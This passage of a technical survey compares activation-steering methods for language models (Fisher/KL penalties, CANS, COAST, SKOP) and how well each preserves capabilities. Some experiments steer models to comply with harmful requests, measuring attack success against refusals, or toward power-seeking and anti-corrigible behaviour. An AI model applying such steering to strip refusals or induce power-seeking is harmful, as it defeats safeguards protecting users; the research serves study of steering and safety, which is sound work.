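The penalty covers only the retain prompts, so it misses side effects on kinds of prompt that the sample lacks. If the sample includes prompts on which the behaviour is supposed to change, the penalty discourages the intended change. Averaging can also hide damage. If steering leaves the output unchanged on 99 prompts and changes it on the hundredth by a KL divergence of 2, the average is only 0.02.

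### Estimating the cost of a small push

Computing the KL divergence exactly means running the steered model again for every candidate edit. For weak steering, a formula gives nearly the same number from the unsteered model. Suppose the edit changes the logit of each token, meaning its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and let δ be the list of these changes. Then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

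where F is the Fisher matrix. Its diagonal entries are p(1 − p) for each token's unsteered probability p, and its entry for two different tokens is minus the product of their probabilities. The expression δᵀFδ equals the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore costs nothing, which is right, because it leaves the probabilities as they were.

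If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, raising one logit by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.01 in the logit changes and a penalty of 0.005. Raising it by 0.4 gives a variance of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.02, so doubling the change in the logit quadruples the penalty. The table compares the formula with exact values for both orders of the KL divergence.

| Logit shift | Formula | Exact, unsteered model first | Exact, steered model first |
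|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

For small shifts, the order of the two models in the KL divergence does not matter. For large shifts, the formula overstates the divergence here, but it can also understate it badly. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and steering raises its logit by 4, the formula gives 0.08, while the exact value with the unsteered model first is 0.39. The formula gives a push a low value wherever the model is confident, even though a strong enough push can overturn a confident answer.

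For an edit to activations, F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction in activation space. If g lists the target gain per unit of movement in each direction, moving along F⁻¹g gives the largest gain for a given change in output on neutral prompts. When F is diagonal, this means dividing each gain by the output's sensitivity to that direction.

In a made-up example with two directions, the gains are 2 and 1 and the Fisher weights are 4 and 0.5. Dividing each gain by its weight gives 0.5 and 2, so the best edit moves mostly in the second direction. Its gain is smaller, but moving that way changes the output on neutral prompts much less. With a limit of 0.015 on the penalty, the best edit is (0.05, 0.2), which has a gain of 0.30. Ordinary steering, which moves in proportion to the gains, reaches 0.21 under the same limit.

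### Setting the strength of a fixed vector

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used a KL bound only to choose the strength of a steering vector meant to make reasoning models write shorter working. For 50 maths questions, they collected the model's own long working and a short version written by GPT-4o, and made a difference-in-means vector from the final-token activations. They added this vector at one layer to every token the model generated.

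To set α they estimated two numbers from the 50 examples. One, a, is how far a unit of the vector moves the logits, and the other, L, limits how quickly that sensitivity changes as the push grows. They proved that

KL ≤ ¼a²α² + ¼Laα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

and solved for a strength that keeps the divergence below ε = 0.001. When L is negligible, the answer is simply α = 2√ε/a. A budget of 0.001 is tight. In the two-token example it allows a shift from 50% to about 52%. Such shifts can accumulate, though, and over 4,000 tokens the budget adds up to 4.

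The bound is weaker in practice than in the proof. Azizi and colleagues took the median of a over their examples, so the rule underestimated the sensitivity of about half of them. The proof also covers an edit to only one activation, but the method steers every generated token, and attention carries the effects of earlier edits to later tokens.

They tested three reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, MATH500 and GSM8K. On MATH500, the 7B model's answers shrank from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.0%, or one more correct problem. The 32B model's answers shrank from 4,508 tokens to 2,222, and accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2%. The baselines were prompts for brevity, early stopping and another steering method, each at a single setting. The KL-bounded vector gave the shortest answers for every model and dataset, and its accuracy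 was at most two points below the best baseline's. These results are good evidence for the vector, but little evidence about the rule for setting its strength.

The better test of the rule was a sweep of α from 0 to 0.5 on the 7B model. As α increased, answers got shorter with little loss of accuracy, until accuracy fell sharply. The rule had chosen a strength close to that point, so the bound can be used to find the end of a vector's usable range without a search over accuracy scores. It can't reduce the damage at an equal target effect, because it doesn't change the vector's direction. The main results also cover only maths problems, so they don't show how the vector affects unrelated inputs.

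### Dual steering

Dual steering uses the Fisher matrix to change the direction. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, worked on the activation h just before the output layer. They started from a linear probe, a vector β for which

P(concept) = logistic(β·h + b)

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability and b is a constant. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to h. This raises the probe's reading, but β may also point towards tokens that have nothing to do with the concept.

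Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" (probability 0.4), "uncle" (0.2) or "friend" (0.4), and we want it to write about a woman half the time. The ideal edit gives "father" and "mother" 0.2 each, "uncle" and "aunt" 0.1 each, and leaves "friend" at 0.4. Ordinary steering may also raise the probability of "friend".

Dual steering moves h in small steps. At each step it solves Fv = β, which gives the direction v = F⁻¹β, the same form as the best direction above. It then moves h along v and recomputes F from the new probabilities, so the quadratic formula has to hold only within a single step.

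Their theorem concerns all the activations at which the probe gives some chosen reading. Among these, the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the unsteered predictions is a point that dual steering can reach. If the probabilities also factorise, that point changes the off-target distribution least. To factorise, the vocabulary must split into pairs, such as father and mother, plus neutral tokens such as "friend", and the chance of "mother" must equal the chance of a female word times the chance of a parent word. The total divergence then splits into two parts:

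KL(total) = m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

where m is the unsteered probability of all the paired words together. Fixing the probe's reading fixes the concept part, so minimising the total minimises the off-target part. The order of the KL divergence matters here. With the steered model first, m would be the steered probability of the paired words, and the method could lower the total by moving probability from pairs to "friend".

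These assumptions are strong. The probe must give the right concept probability at every activation with the chosen reading, including those unlike its training data, which Park and colleagues call a stringent requirement. Factorisation fails if the model gives "father" nine times the probability of "mother" but gives "uncle" and "aunt" equal probability. When nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", F contains almost no information about "mother", and the equation for v has no usable solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of F, which first spreads the probability over more tokens. The theorem does not cover this change.

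Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as changing a verb to its third-person form or English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. The only baseline was ordinary steering along the same direction, which makes a good ablation because the two methods differ only in whether they take account of F. The paper's plots show off-target change against the probability of the target concept, so the methods can be compared at the same target probability. As that probability approached 1, dual steering changed the off-target distribution less than ordinary steering did, and it also changed the ranking of the other tokens less.

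The advantage of dual steering depends on the vector. For several concepts, adding a difference-in-means vector already kept probability within the pairs and kept off-target divergence low. In those cases, dual steering mainly helped with the ranking of the other tokens. Since engineers mostly use difference-in-means vectors, the practical gain could be much smaller than in the clearest plots.

The experiments also measure only next-token probabilities after steering one activation. They don't measure the quality of a steered answer, and the main results contain no exam scores. The method applies to the last layer, whereas most steering happens in middle layers. Park and colleagues leave the extension to those layers for future work.

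### Minimally Invasive Steering

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also steer just before the output layer, but they steer whole answers. Their method fits a new set of vectors for each prompt, with one vector for each position in the answer. It applies the penalty to the prompt that the model is answering and uses no retain set of neutral prompts. Because the vectors are not reused for other prompts, the side effect it limits is distortion of the answer itself, including text that exploits the scoring system.

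The vectors start at zero and the method repeats four steps:

1. Sample 16 or 32 answers from the steered model.
2. Score each answer with an external reward, such as another model's rating.
3. Push each position's vector towards the tokens in above-average answers and away from those in below-average ones.
4. Pull each vector u back by λF̄u, the slope of the quadratic penalty ½uᵀF̄u.

After 16 or 32 rounds, the method returns the best answer it has sampled. If the pushes settled at a constant g, steps 3 and 4 would balance at u = F̄⁻¹g/λ, which is the same direction as before.

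The penalty replaces the KL divergence between whole answers, which is harder to compute. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the steered model writes. Changing the vector at token 5 changes the probabilities there and also which texts the model continues from token 6 onward. Estimates of this indirect effect from samples are noisy, so Entesari and colleagues ignore it and estimate F̄ once, from the unsteered answers of the first round. They prove that the slope of their penalty differs from the true slope by an error proportional to the square of the vectors' size. This error is negligible for weak steering, but the theorem does not cover strong steering or errors that build up over many rounds.

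Their experiments used four instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. A small reward model scored the answers to 500 questions from a dataset of human preferences. They also tested the three smaller models on 120 programming problems, where the score was the share of tests that the code passed. The baselines were best-of-N, which samples the same number of unsteered answers and keeps the best, and AISP, an earlier method that steers at the same place.

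Entesari and colleagues report that their method had the highest mean reward in six of the seven settings, including a tie with best-of-N at 73.3% on code with Llama-3-8B. In the seventh, preference questions with the same model, AISP scored 11.07 and their method 10.80. Gains in the other five settings were modest, such as 76.1% of tests passed on Gemma-3-4B against 73.9% for best-of-N. Steered answers were about as free of repetition as unsteered ones and about as close in meaning to the prompt. Entesari and colleagues did not test general capabilities.

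This matching fixed the number of samples, not the target effect. A smaller experiment, on 100 preference questions with the 1.2B model, gives a more useful comparison because it also measured KL divergence and switched the penalty off:

| Method | Reward | KL from the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
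| Penalty on the length of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |

Adding the Fisher penalty cut the divergence by about 70% without lowering the reward. The 0.29 gain in reward may be due to chance, since rewards varied by more than 3 points between prompts, but the drop in divergence was several times the variation between prompts. The divergence is summed over an answer, so a total of 47.5 averages about 0.09 per token for an answer of 512 tokens, the maximum allowed. That is roughly the divergence produced by changing a token's probability from 80% to 60%.

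The other rows are less informative about which penalty is best. Penalising length almost stopped the steering, which suggests that the same λ was far too strong for that penalty. The direct KL penalty did worse on both counts, probably because its estimated slope was noisy, though Entesari and colleagues did not establish the cause. They measured KL divergence on answers written by the unsteered model, so the figures leave out what happens once a steered answer diverges from what the unsteered model would write. On the preference questions, the method had optimised against the same model that scored the final answers, so a higher reward there is weak evidence of a better answer.

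### CANS

*CANS* (Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering; Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fits the general objective best, because its penalty uses neutral text and its evaluation covers general capability. Each FeedForward step in a transformer first computes a long list of numbers, the neurons' activations, and then combines them into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. *CANS* multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed number specific to that neuron, which is close to 1 for most neurons. These multipliers can go into the weights that combine the activations, so the steered model takes no extra computation.

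The method estimates two numbers for each neuron. The gain g measures how much the target improves as the neuron's multiplier rises. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues collected answers from the unsteered model and marked the words whose probability steering should change. For safety, steering should raise the probability of the first refusal phrase, such as "not ethical", in each of 256 refusals. For toxicity, it should lower the probability of the offensive words in 500 completions. For truthfulness, it should raise the probability of the key phrases in 133 or 108 correct answers, depending on the model. One backward pass per answer, the calculation also used in training to find gradients, gives the gains for all neurons at once.

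The cost F comes from passages of Wikipedia text. The unsteered model wrote four continuations of each passage, up to 64 tokens long. For every continuation, Wu and colleagues computed how fast its log-probability changes with each multiplier, then squared the result and averaged. Each neuron's multiplier is

1 + s · g / (F + d)

where d is a small constant that stops neurons with a tiny F from changing too much, and the budget ε sets s. For safety and toxicity they also limited the multipliers to between 0.25 and 1.75. Without the limit, some would have been more than 20 or 40 away from 1, far outside the range where the quadratic formula holds.

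CANS keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it leaves out interactions between neurons. If ten neurons push the output in the same direction and all change by the same amount, the true divergence is ten times the diagonal estimate. Wu and colleagues checked the estimate by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time. Nearly all the predicted divergences were within 20% of the measured ones, so overlap between neurons was evidently not a serious problem in those tests.

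For each of the three targets, they steered Qwen3-4B and one Llama model. Capability is the average score on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and IFEval (instruction following). Each cell below gives the percentage of unwanted outputs, then capability, at the strength where the method had the fewest unwanted outputs. The baselines are the fine-tuned models and "gradient only", a simpler way of scaling neurons.

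| Target and model | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | Gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 2.8 / 65.1 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
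| Untrue answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| Untrue answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

The comparison is not matched, because each method reaches a different target effect. In most rows, CANS still had both fewer unwanted outputs and higher capability. It lost about a point of capability or less in five of the six settings, and 3.6 points in the sixth, safety on Llama-3-8B.

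We can learn little from the comparison with ordinary steering vectors, because these vectors barely produced the target effect and so cannot be matched on it with a vector that works. Wu and colleagues made them from multiple-choice versions of their examples. On Qwen3-4B at the highest strength, the vector lowered the rate of harmful answers from 15.5% to 14.0% and reduced capability by 9.4 points. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers rose slightly at every strength they tried. The fine-tuned models are also a doubtful baseline, since training stopped as soon as a model fell below CANS on capability or beat it on the target.

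The gradient-only baseline is the closest test of removing the penalty. It ranks neurons by g alone and multiplies the top 8,000 (1,000 for truthfulness) by the same factor. Wu and colleagues report its results at five strengths, so it can be roughly matched with CANS. On Llama-3-8B safety, gradient-only kept about the same capability as CANS (65.8 against 65.3) only at a strength where 5.3% of attacks succeeded, against 1.0% with CANS. On Llama-3.1-8B truthfulness, its capability score had already fallen to 71.8 when 8.3% of answers were untrue, while CANS scored 73.0 with 0.8% untrue.

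CANS showed no such advantage on safety for Qwen3-4B. Gradient-only scored 73.5 on capability with 2.3% of attacks succeeding, and CANS scored 73.4 with 1.8%. At weaker settings, where about 10% of attacks succeeded, gradient-only was ahead by 0.7 points, or about 12 of 1,651 questions. The large apparent gain for CANS in the table comes from gradient-only's strongest setting, which stopped three more attacks out of 400 but lowered capability by 2 points.

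CANS differs from the baseline both in using the Fisher cost and in giving every neuron its own multiplier instead of scaling a selected group equally. Some of the gain could come from the individual multipliers rather than the Fisher cost. A cleaner test would keep the CANS formula and set every F to the same value, but Wu and colleagues report no such run.

### Whether low divergence predicts retained ability

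All of this relies on KL divergence being a good proxy for damage. Wu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by doubling the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, choosing groups with different Fisher costs. They measured both the divergence on continuations of Wikipedia text and the capability scores. Capability fell as divergence rose, which supports the proxy, but only for one model and for edits that were not aimed at any behaviour. The test doesn't show whether KL divergence can rank two steering methods that both do little damage, which is the comparison an engineer usually has to make.

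They also replaced the Wikipedia passages with instruction-following prompts, leaving every other setting unchanged. The model kept its capabilities about as well with either source, and sometimes better with Wikipedia, so the retain set did not need to resemble the benchmarks. This is probably because CANS applies the penalty to neurons, and a neuron that matters for continuing an encyclopaedia article probably matters for a lot of other text too. A penalty on the direction of a single vector might not carry over as well.

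The retain set and the benchmarks can miss changes in behaviours they do not contain. CANS makes a model safer by raising the probability of refusal words, so an obvious side effect to check for is refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Wu and colleagues did not measure these refusals. A large rise in them could leave both the KL divergence and the capability scores nearly unchanged, because Wikipedia passages and exam questions give a model almost no reason to refuse.

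KL-then-steer, the method of Stickland and colleagues, trains the model's weights with the same penalty. It relies on the penalty not carrying over fully to jailbreak prompts, where steering still has to work. A retain set of ordinary questions may not protect borderline but harmless requests. An engineer who wants to protect them would have to include some in the retain set and test the result on others like them.

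## Removing the directions that carry other abilities

CANS limits the change to neurons that matter for neutral text. An engineer can treat a steering vector similarly, by removing the part of it that points along a direction that other abilities use. If u is such a direction, scaled to length 1, plain projection replaces v with

v′ = v − (v·u)u

The dot product v·u measures how far v extends along u, and subtracting that much of u from v leaves a vector v′ at right angles to u. With v = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), v·u is 3 and v′ is (0, 4). Adding v′ at any strength doesn't change the activation's component along u.

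Projection is easy when the side effect itself shows which direction to remove. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector for analogies that, at strengths above 2, often made a model repeat the word "imagine" endlessly. The vector overlapped with the direction that raises the score of the token "Imagine" at the output. Projecting the troublesome token directions out of the vector shortened it by only 1–5% and stopped the repetition. At the strengths that worked in practice, 0.5 to 1, the original and projected vectors performed about equally well.

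For arithmetic or reading comprehension, nobody knows u in advance, and removing directions at random would mostly remove ones that do not affect the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of a random perturbation falls in such directions. Adding a random component at right angles to a steering vector therefore barely changed how strongly the text showed the target trait, even when the component was about as long as the vector. Many different vectors can produce the same target effect, which leaves room to choose a less damaging one.

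Even with the right u, the guarantee holds only at the layer where the engineer adds the vector. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn a push along one direction into a change along another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions could still change how strongly the model represented the other. It proposes a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if intervening on either one leaves the model's representation of the other equally strong throughout the network.

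### COAST

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the need for a list of abilities. Their method, COAST (Collateral-damage Minimizing Activation Steering), gives every direction a cost and looks for the cheapest edit that achieves a fixed amount of steering. Moving an activation from h to x costs

J(x) = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

If Σ is the average of ffᵀ over the directions f of all the other concepts, J equals the collateral damage, defined as the average squared change in those concepts. Nobody can list all the concepts, so the method replaces this matrix with the second moment of the activations, the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. For a direction w of length 1, wᵀΣw is then the average of (w·h)², so a change along w increases J more if ordinary activations have large components along w.

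COAST scales h and the target direction d to length 1 and minimises J under two conditions:

‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = t

The first keeps the activation's length, which COAST restores afterwards. The second fixes the amount of steering, since t is the cosine similarity that the steered activation must have with the target direction. The solution has the form

x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σh − ½μd)

where I is the identity matrix and λ and μ are numbers that enforce the two conditions. For any λ, the condition d·x = t determines μ:

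μ = 2 · (dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σh − t) / (dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d)

This leaves one equation in λ, which requires x to have length 1. It has no simple closed form, so a computer finds its roots numerically and keeps the one that gives the lowest J.

A two-dimensional example shows what the cost matrix does. With both conditions in force, only two points in a plane have the right length and the right alignment, so the example drops the length condition by setting λ = 0. The solution becomes

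x − h = (t − d·h) · Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

which has the same form as the best edits under a KL penalty, with Σ in place of the Fisher matrix. Let Σ have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let d = (1, 1)/√2. Each edit below moves the activation exactly one unit along d.

| Edit | Components | Length | Cost J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (1, 1)/√2 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Remove the first direction, then rescale | (0, 2)/√2 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
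| Least cost | (0.2, 1.8)/√2 | 1.28 | 1.8 |

The penalty for plain addition is 9 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 5. The smallest possible penalty is 9 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.62 = 1.8. The edit that achieves it is 28% longer but moves mostly in the direction that ordinary activations use less. Plain projection comes close to this minimum. It removes the high-penalty direction entirely, whereas COAST keeps a little of it because that direction also contributes to the target.

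If a shift of a given size has equal side effects in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula above reduces to plain vector addition. With the length condition, it reduces to Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which rotates h straight towards d. Nguyen and colleagues prove that Slerp is optimal when the other concepts point in all directions equally, when the aim is to guard against the worst possible concept at right angles to d, and when the aim is to guard against the worst possible concept nearly at right angles to d. Plain addition and rotation are therefore the best choices only if side effects are assumed to be equal in every direction.

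The second moment may be the wrong measure of the damage an edit does. If steering does damage by putting the model into states that never occurred in training, as Stickland and colleagues suggested, a push should count for less along directions where activations are usually large. A push of one unit is less unusual along a direction where activations often have a size of 3 than along one where they usually have a size of 1. Using Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ would reflect this. In the example, plain addition would then score 0.56 and COAST's edit 1.62, and the edit with the lowest score would be (1.8, 0.2)/√2, the mirror image of COAST's. Nguyen and colleagues' correlation between collateral damage and lost accuracy can't show which measure is right, because they pooled many steering strengths, and a harder push raises both measures.

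### What COAST's cost matrix added

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests and measured the attack success rate. At each of two places in every layer, they computed a separate target direction as the difference between the mean activations on 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. They measured capability as accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each.

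Against plain addition, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher at an equal attack success rate. Against Angular Steering, its attack success rate was up to 30% higher. These are best cases from trade-off plots, and the methods differed in more than Σ. Angular Steering used a single direction for all layers. COAST also set a separate target for each token:

t = cos θ · |d·h|

where θ is the steering setting, from 0° to 180°. A token whose activation has almost nothing to do with the target direction gets a target near zero and so hardly moves. Plain addition had no such adjustment and pushed every token equally hard.

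The Slerp baseline isolates the effect of Σ because it used the same directions and per-token targets as COAST but penalized movement in every direction equally. The table gives averages over all settings of θ, with Slerp first and COAST second.

| Model | Attack success, Slerp / COAST | Accuracy, Slerp / COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% / 52.1% | 66.0% / 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% / 54.8% | 60.1% / 60.4% |
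| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% / 6.9% | 71.4% / 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% / 19.5% | 71.9% / 72.2% |

The largest difference in accuracy is about a third of a point, or two questions out of 600. COAST had a higher attack success rate on three models, but its lead exceeded half a point only on Llama-3.2-3B. I think the cost matrix made very little difference averaged over the sweep, and most of COAST's lead over plain addition must come from what it shares with Slerp. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these results more strongly, as a gain in steering without lost capability.

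One likely reason is that they replaced the exact solution with an approximation, which starts from Slerp's answer and takes a single step downhill on J. This keeps the slowdown to between 0.9% and 4% of the unsteered model's speed. They first rescale Σ so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. With their step size of 0.3, the step removes about 60% of the disturbance along that eigenvalue's direction, but only 0.6% along a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.01. COAST as tested is therefore Slerp with a correction along the few directions with the largest eigenvalues. The experiments don't show whether the exact solution would do better.

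The per-token targets probably explain much of why the method does little damage. *Angular Steering* (2025) had rotated activations in the plane of h and d, the same plane that Slerp uses. Benchmark scores fell sharply at most angles and returned to normal only near 90°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, activations tend to be nearly at right angles to any given direction, so rotating them to 90° hardly moves them. Nguyen and colleagues' targets never exceed an activation's existing alignment, which keeps most tokens near 90°, where rotation does little harm.

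### How steering redirects attention

COAST measures a direction's side effects without examining how the model uses that direction. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts from a specific mechanism by which steering can cause side effects, making the model attend to the wrong words.

Attention in each layer consists of many heads working in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a short vector called a query, q, and for each token in the text so far a key, k. The score of a token is

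s = q·k / √n

where n is the number of components in the query. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to eˢ, and uses them to decide how much information to take from each token. Query steering adds αr to the query, where r is usually a difference-in-means vector made from queries. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so all that matters is how steering changes the gap between two tokens a and b:

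change in (s_a − s_b) = α · r·(k_a − k_b) / √n

In an invented example that leaves out the √n, a head's query is (4, 0). A price token has the key (1, 0), and nine filler words have the key (0, 1). The price scores 4 and the fillers 0, so the price gets 86% of the attention. Adding r = (0, 2) to the query raises the fillers' score to 2, and the price's share drops to 45%. The difference between the two keys is (1, −1), and removing r's component along that direction leaves (1, 1). With this vector added instead, the scores are 5 and 1, so the gap is 4 again and the price's share returns to 86%.

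Real heads concentrate their attention in much this way. In texts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens, which they call the focus tokens, received 80% of a head's attention. They call the rest the tail. With a power-seeking vector at strength 4, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the total attention in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one generated token. The steered model also made mistakes that fit the explanation, such as replying that the cost of the pizza was not provided when a maths problem had stated the price of a pizza delivery.

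### How SKOP builds the projection

Their method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), removes the parts of r that move attention from focus tokens to the tail. It uses a retain set of 4,000 examples, covering maths, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, and has three steps:

1. For each head, run the unsteered model on the retain set, pair focus tokens with tail tokens, and average (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ over the pairs. Call this matrix M.
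2. Find the main directions of M, as many as it takes to account for 90% of its total, and project r off all of them.
3. Rank the heads by rᵀMr / ‖r‖², and use the projected vector only in the top 20%. The other heads keep the original vector.

The average squared change in the gap between a focus token and a tail token is α²rᵀMr/n. This has the same quadratic form as COAST's penalty, but uses the second moment of key differences instead of activations. SKOP removes the directions that change the gap most, instead of weighing that change against their contribution to the target. Because the formula squares the change, SKOP also removes any component that would have strengthened attention to the focus tokens.

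Luo and colleagues tested SKOP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-9B-IT. GPT-4o scored the steered answers from 1 to 4 for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and a behaviour related to corrigibility, and a separate benchmark measured truthfulness. The capability score in the table is the average across four tests covering instruction following, science questions, common sense and maths.

| | Behaviours, Llama | Truthfulness, Llama | Capability, Llama | Behaviours, Gemma | Truthfulness, Gemma | Capability, Gemma |
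|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 1.58 | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| Vector in the residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 | 2.38 | 79.3 | 21.7 |
| Angular Steering | 2.12 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 1.83 | 68.1 | 45.8 |
| Plain query steering | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 2.15 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 2.30 | 74.8 | 50.0 |

On Llama, SKOP produced almost the same target effect as plain query steering but reduced capability by 4 points instead of 33. On Gemma, it reduced capability by 7 points instead of 32. Most of the remaining damage was in maths, where scores fell by about 9 points on Llama and 13 on Gemma.

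The comparison with the other methods is less fair. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise its target effect and then measured capability at that strength, so the table shows every baseline near its most damaging setting. A residual-stream vector made Llama much more truthful than SKOP did. At a lower strength, it might have matched SKOP's truthfulness while reducing capability by much less than 39 points.

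### Which part of the vector did the damage

The better evidence comes from experiments on Llama at a fixed steering strength of 4. Luo and colleagues split the vector in each of the riskiest 20% of heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then steered those heads with one part at a time. Capability here is the average of common sense and maths only. The last column is the share of cases in which focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the attention.

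| Vector in the riskiest heads | Truthfulness | Capability | Attention lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part produced 88% of the whole vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss of capability. The removed part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss.

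In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues steered all the heads and tested whether SKOP works simply by making the vectors weaker. They shortened the original vectors in the riskiest heads to the length they would have after projection, without changing their direction. This gave a truthfulness score of 64.5 and a capability score of 36.4. SKOP had nearly the same truthfulness, 64.1, but its capability score was 62.6, about 26 points higher. Switching off steering in the riskiest heads, a simpler way to use the same information, scored lower than SKOP on both truthfulness (58.2) and capability (56.6).

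In another test at strength 5, Llama answered 100 maths problems while being steered towards power-seeking. Plain query steering cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 53%, while SKOP cut it to 70%. The power-seeking scores were nearly equal, at 2.50 with plain steering and 2.43 with SKOP, compared with 1.15 without steering. The model wrongly claimed that the problem left out information in 11% of its answers with plain steering and 1% with SKOP.

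Long texts make the problem worse, because a few important tokens compete with many others. Luo and colleagues hid facts in texts of up to 16,000 tokens and steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks. At the longest length, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with plain query steering. SKOP also put more of the answers in quotation marks, 71.6% against 36.4%. At 1,000 tokens, plain query steering did so more often, 88.5% against 84.6%. They ran this test on one model with one formatting instruction.

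How well the projection works depends on the retain set, but even a narrow set helps. A set containing only reading comprehension raised average capability from 26.6 to 42.7, recovering about half of what plain steering lost. The mixed set recovered nearly 90%, but it included examples from the same maths dataset that Luo and colleagues used for testing, so the reading-only figure is a better guide to abilities missing from the retain set.

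SKOP's main restriction is that it applies only to steering vectors in a head's query. Such a vector changes that head's attention only through the formula above. A vector in the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and the FeedForward step at once, so there is no single term to correct. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work, though most steering that engineers do is in the residual stream.

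### When the target and other abilities share directions

Projecting out a direction assumes that the target effect does not depend on it. If the steering vector d and the removed direction u both have length 1, the projected vector moves activations only 1 − (d·u)² as far along d. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, a quarter of that movement is lost, and the engineer has to raise the strength by a third to recover it. At 0.9, 81% is lost, and recovering it takes more than five times the strength, which also magnifies the vector's other side effects.

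Before developing SKOP, Luo and colleagues tried projecting r off the main directions in which keys vary, so that steering could hardly change attention. They based this on null-space constraints, which restrict steering so that it has almost no effect on chosen inputs. Capability recovered, but removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect on truthfulness. Query steering works by changing attention, and the projection largely prevented those changes.

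SKOP removes fewer useful directions, but the same trade-off appears when it removes more. The next table shows results for power-seeking on Gemma. Without steering, the model scores 1.62 for power-seeking and 57.0 for capability.

| Directions removed per head | Power-seeking | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.61 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 43.6 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 48.3 |
| 44 (SKOP's default) | 2.25 | 50.0 |
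| 180 | 2.09 | 50.6 |

Removing the first two directions recovered 31 points of capability with a small loss of steering. Removing the next 42 recovered 6 points and reduced steering by twice as much. At the default setting, SKOP kept about 64% of the increase in power-seeking. These figures conflict with the main comparison, where plain query steering on Gemma scored 1.93 for power-seeking, less than SKOP's 2.25. Luo and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is uncertain how much steering SKOP loses on Gemma.

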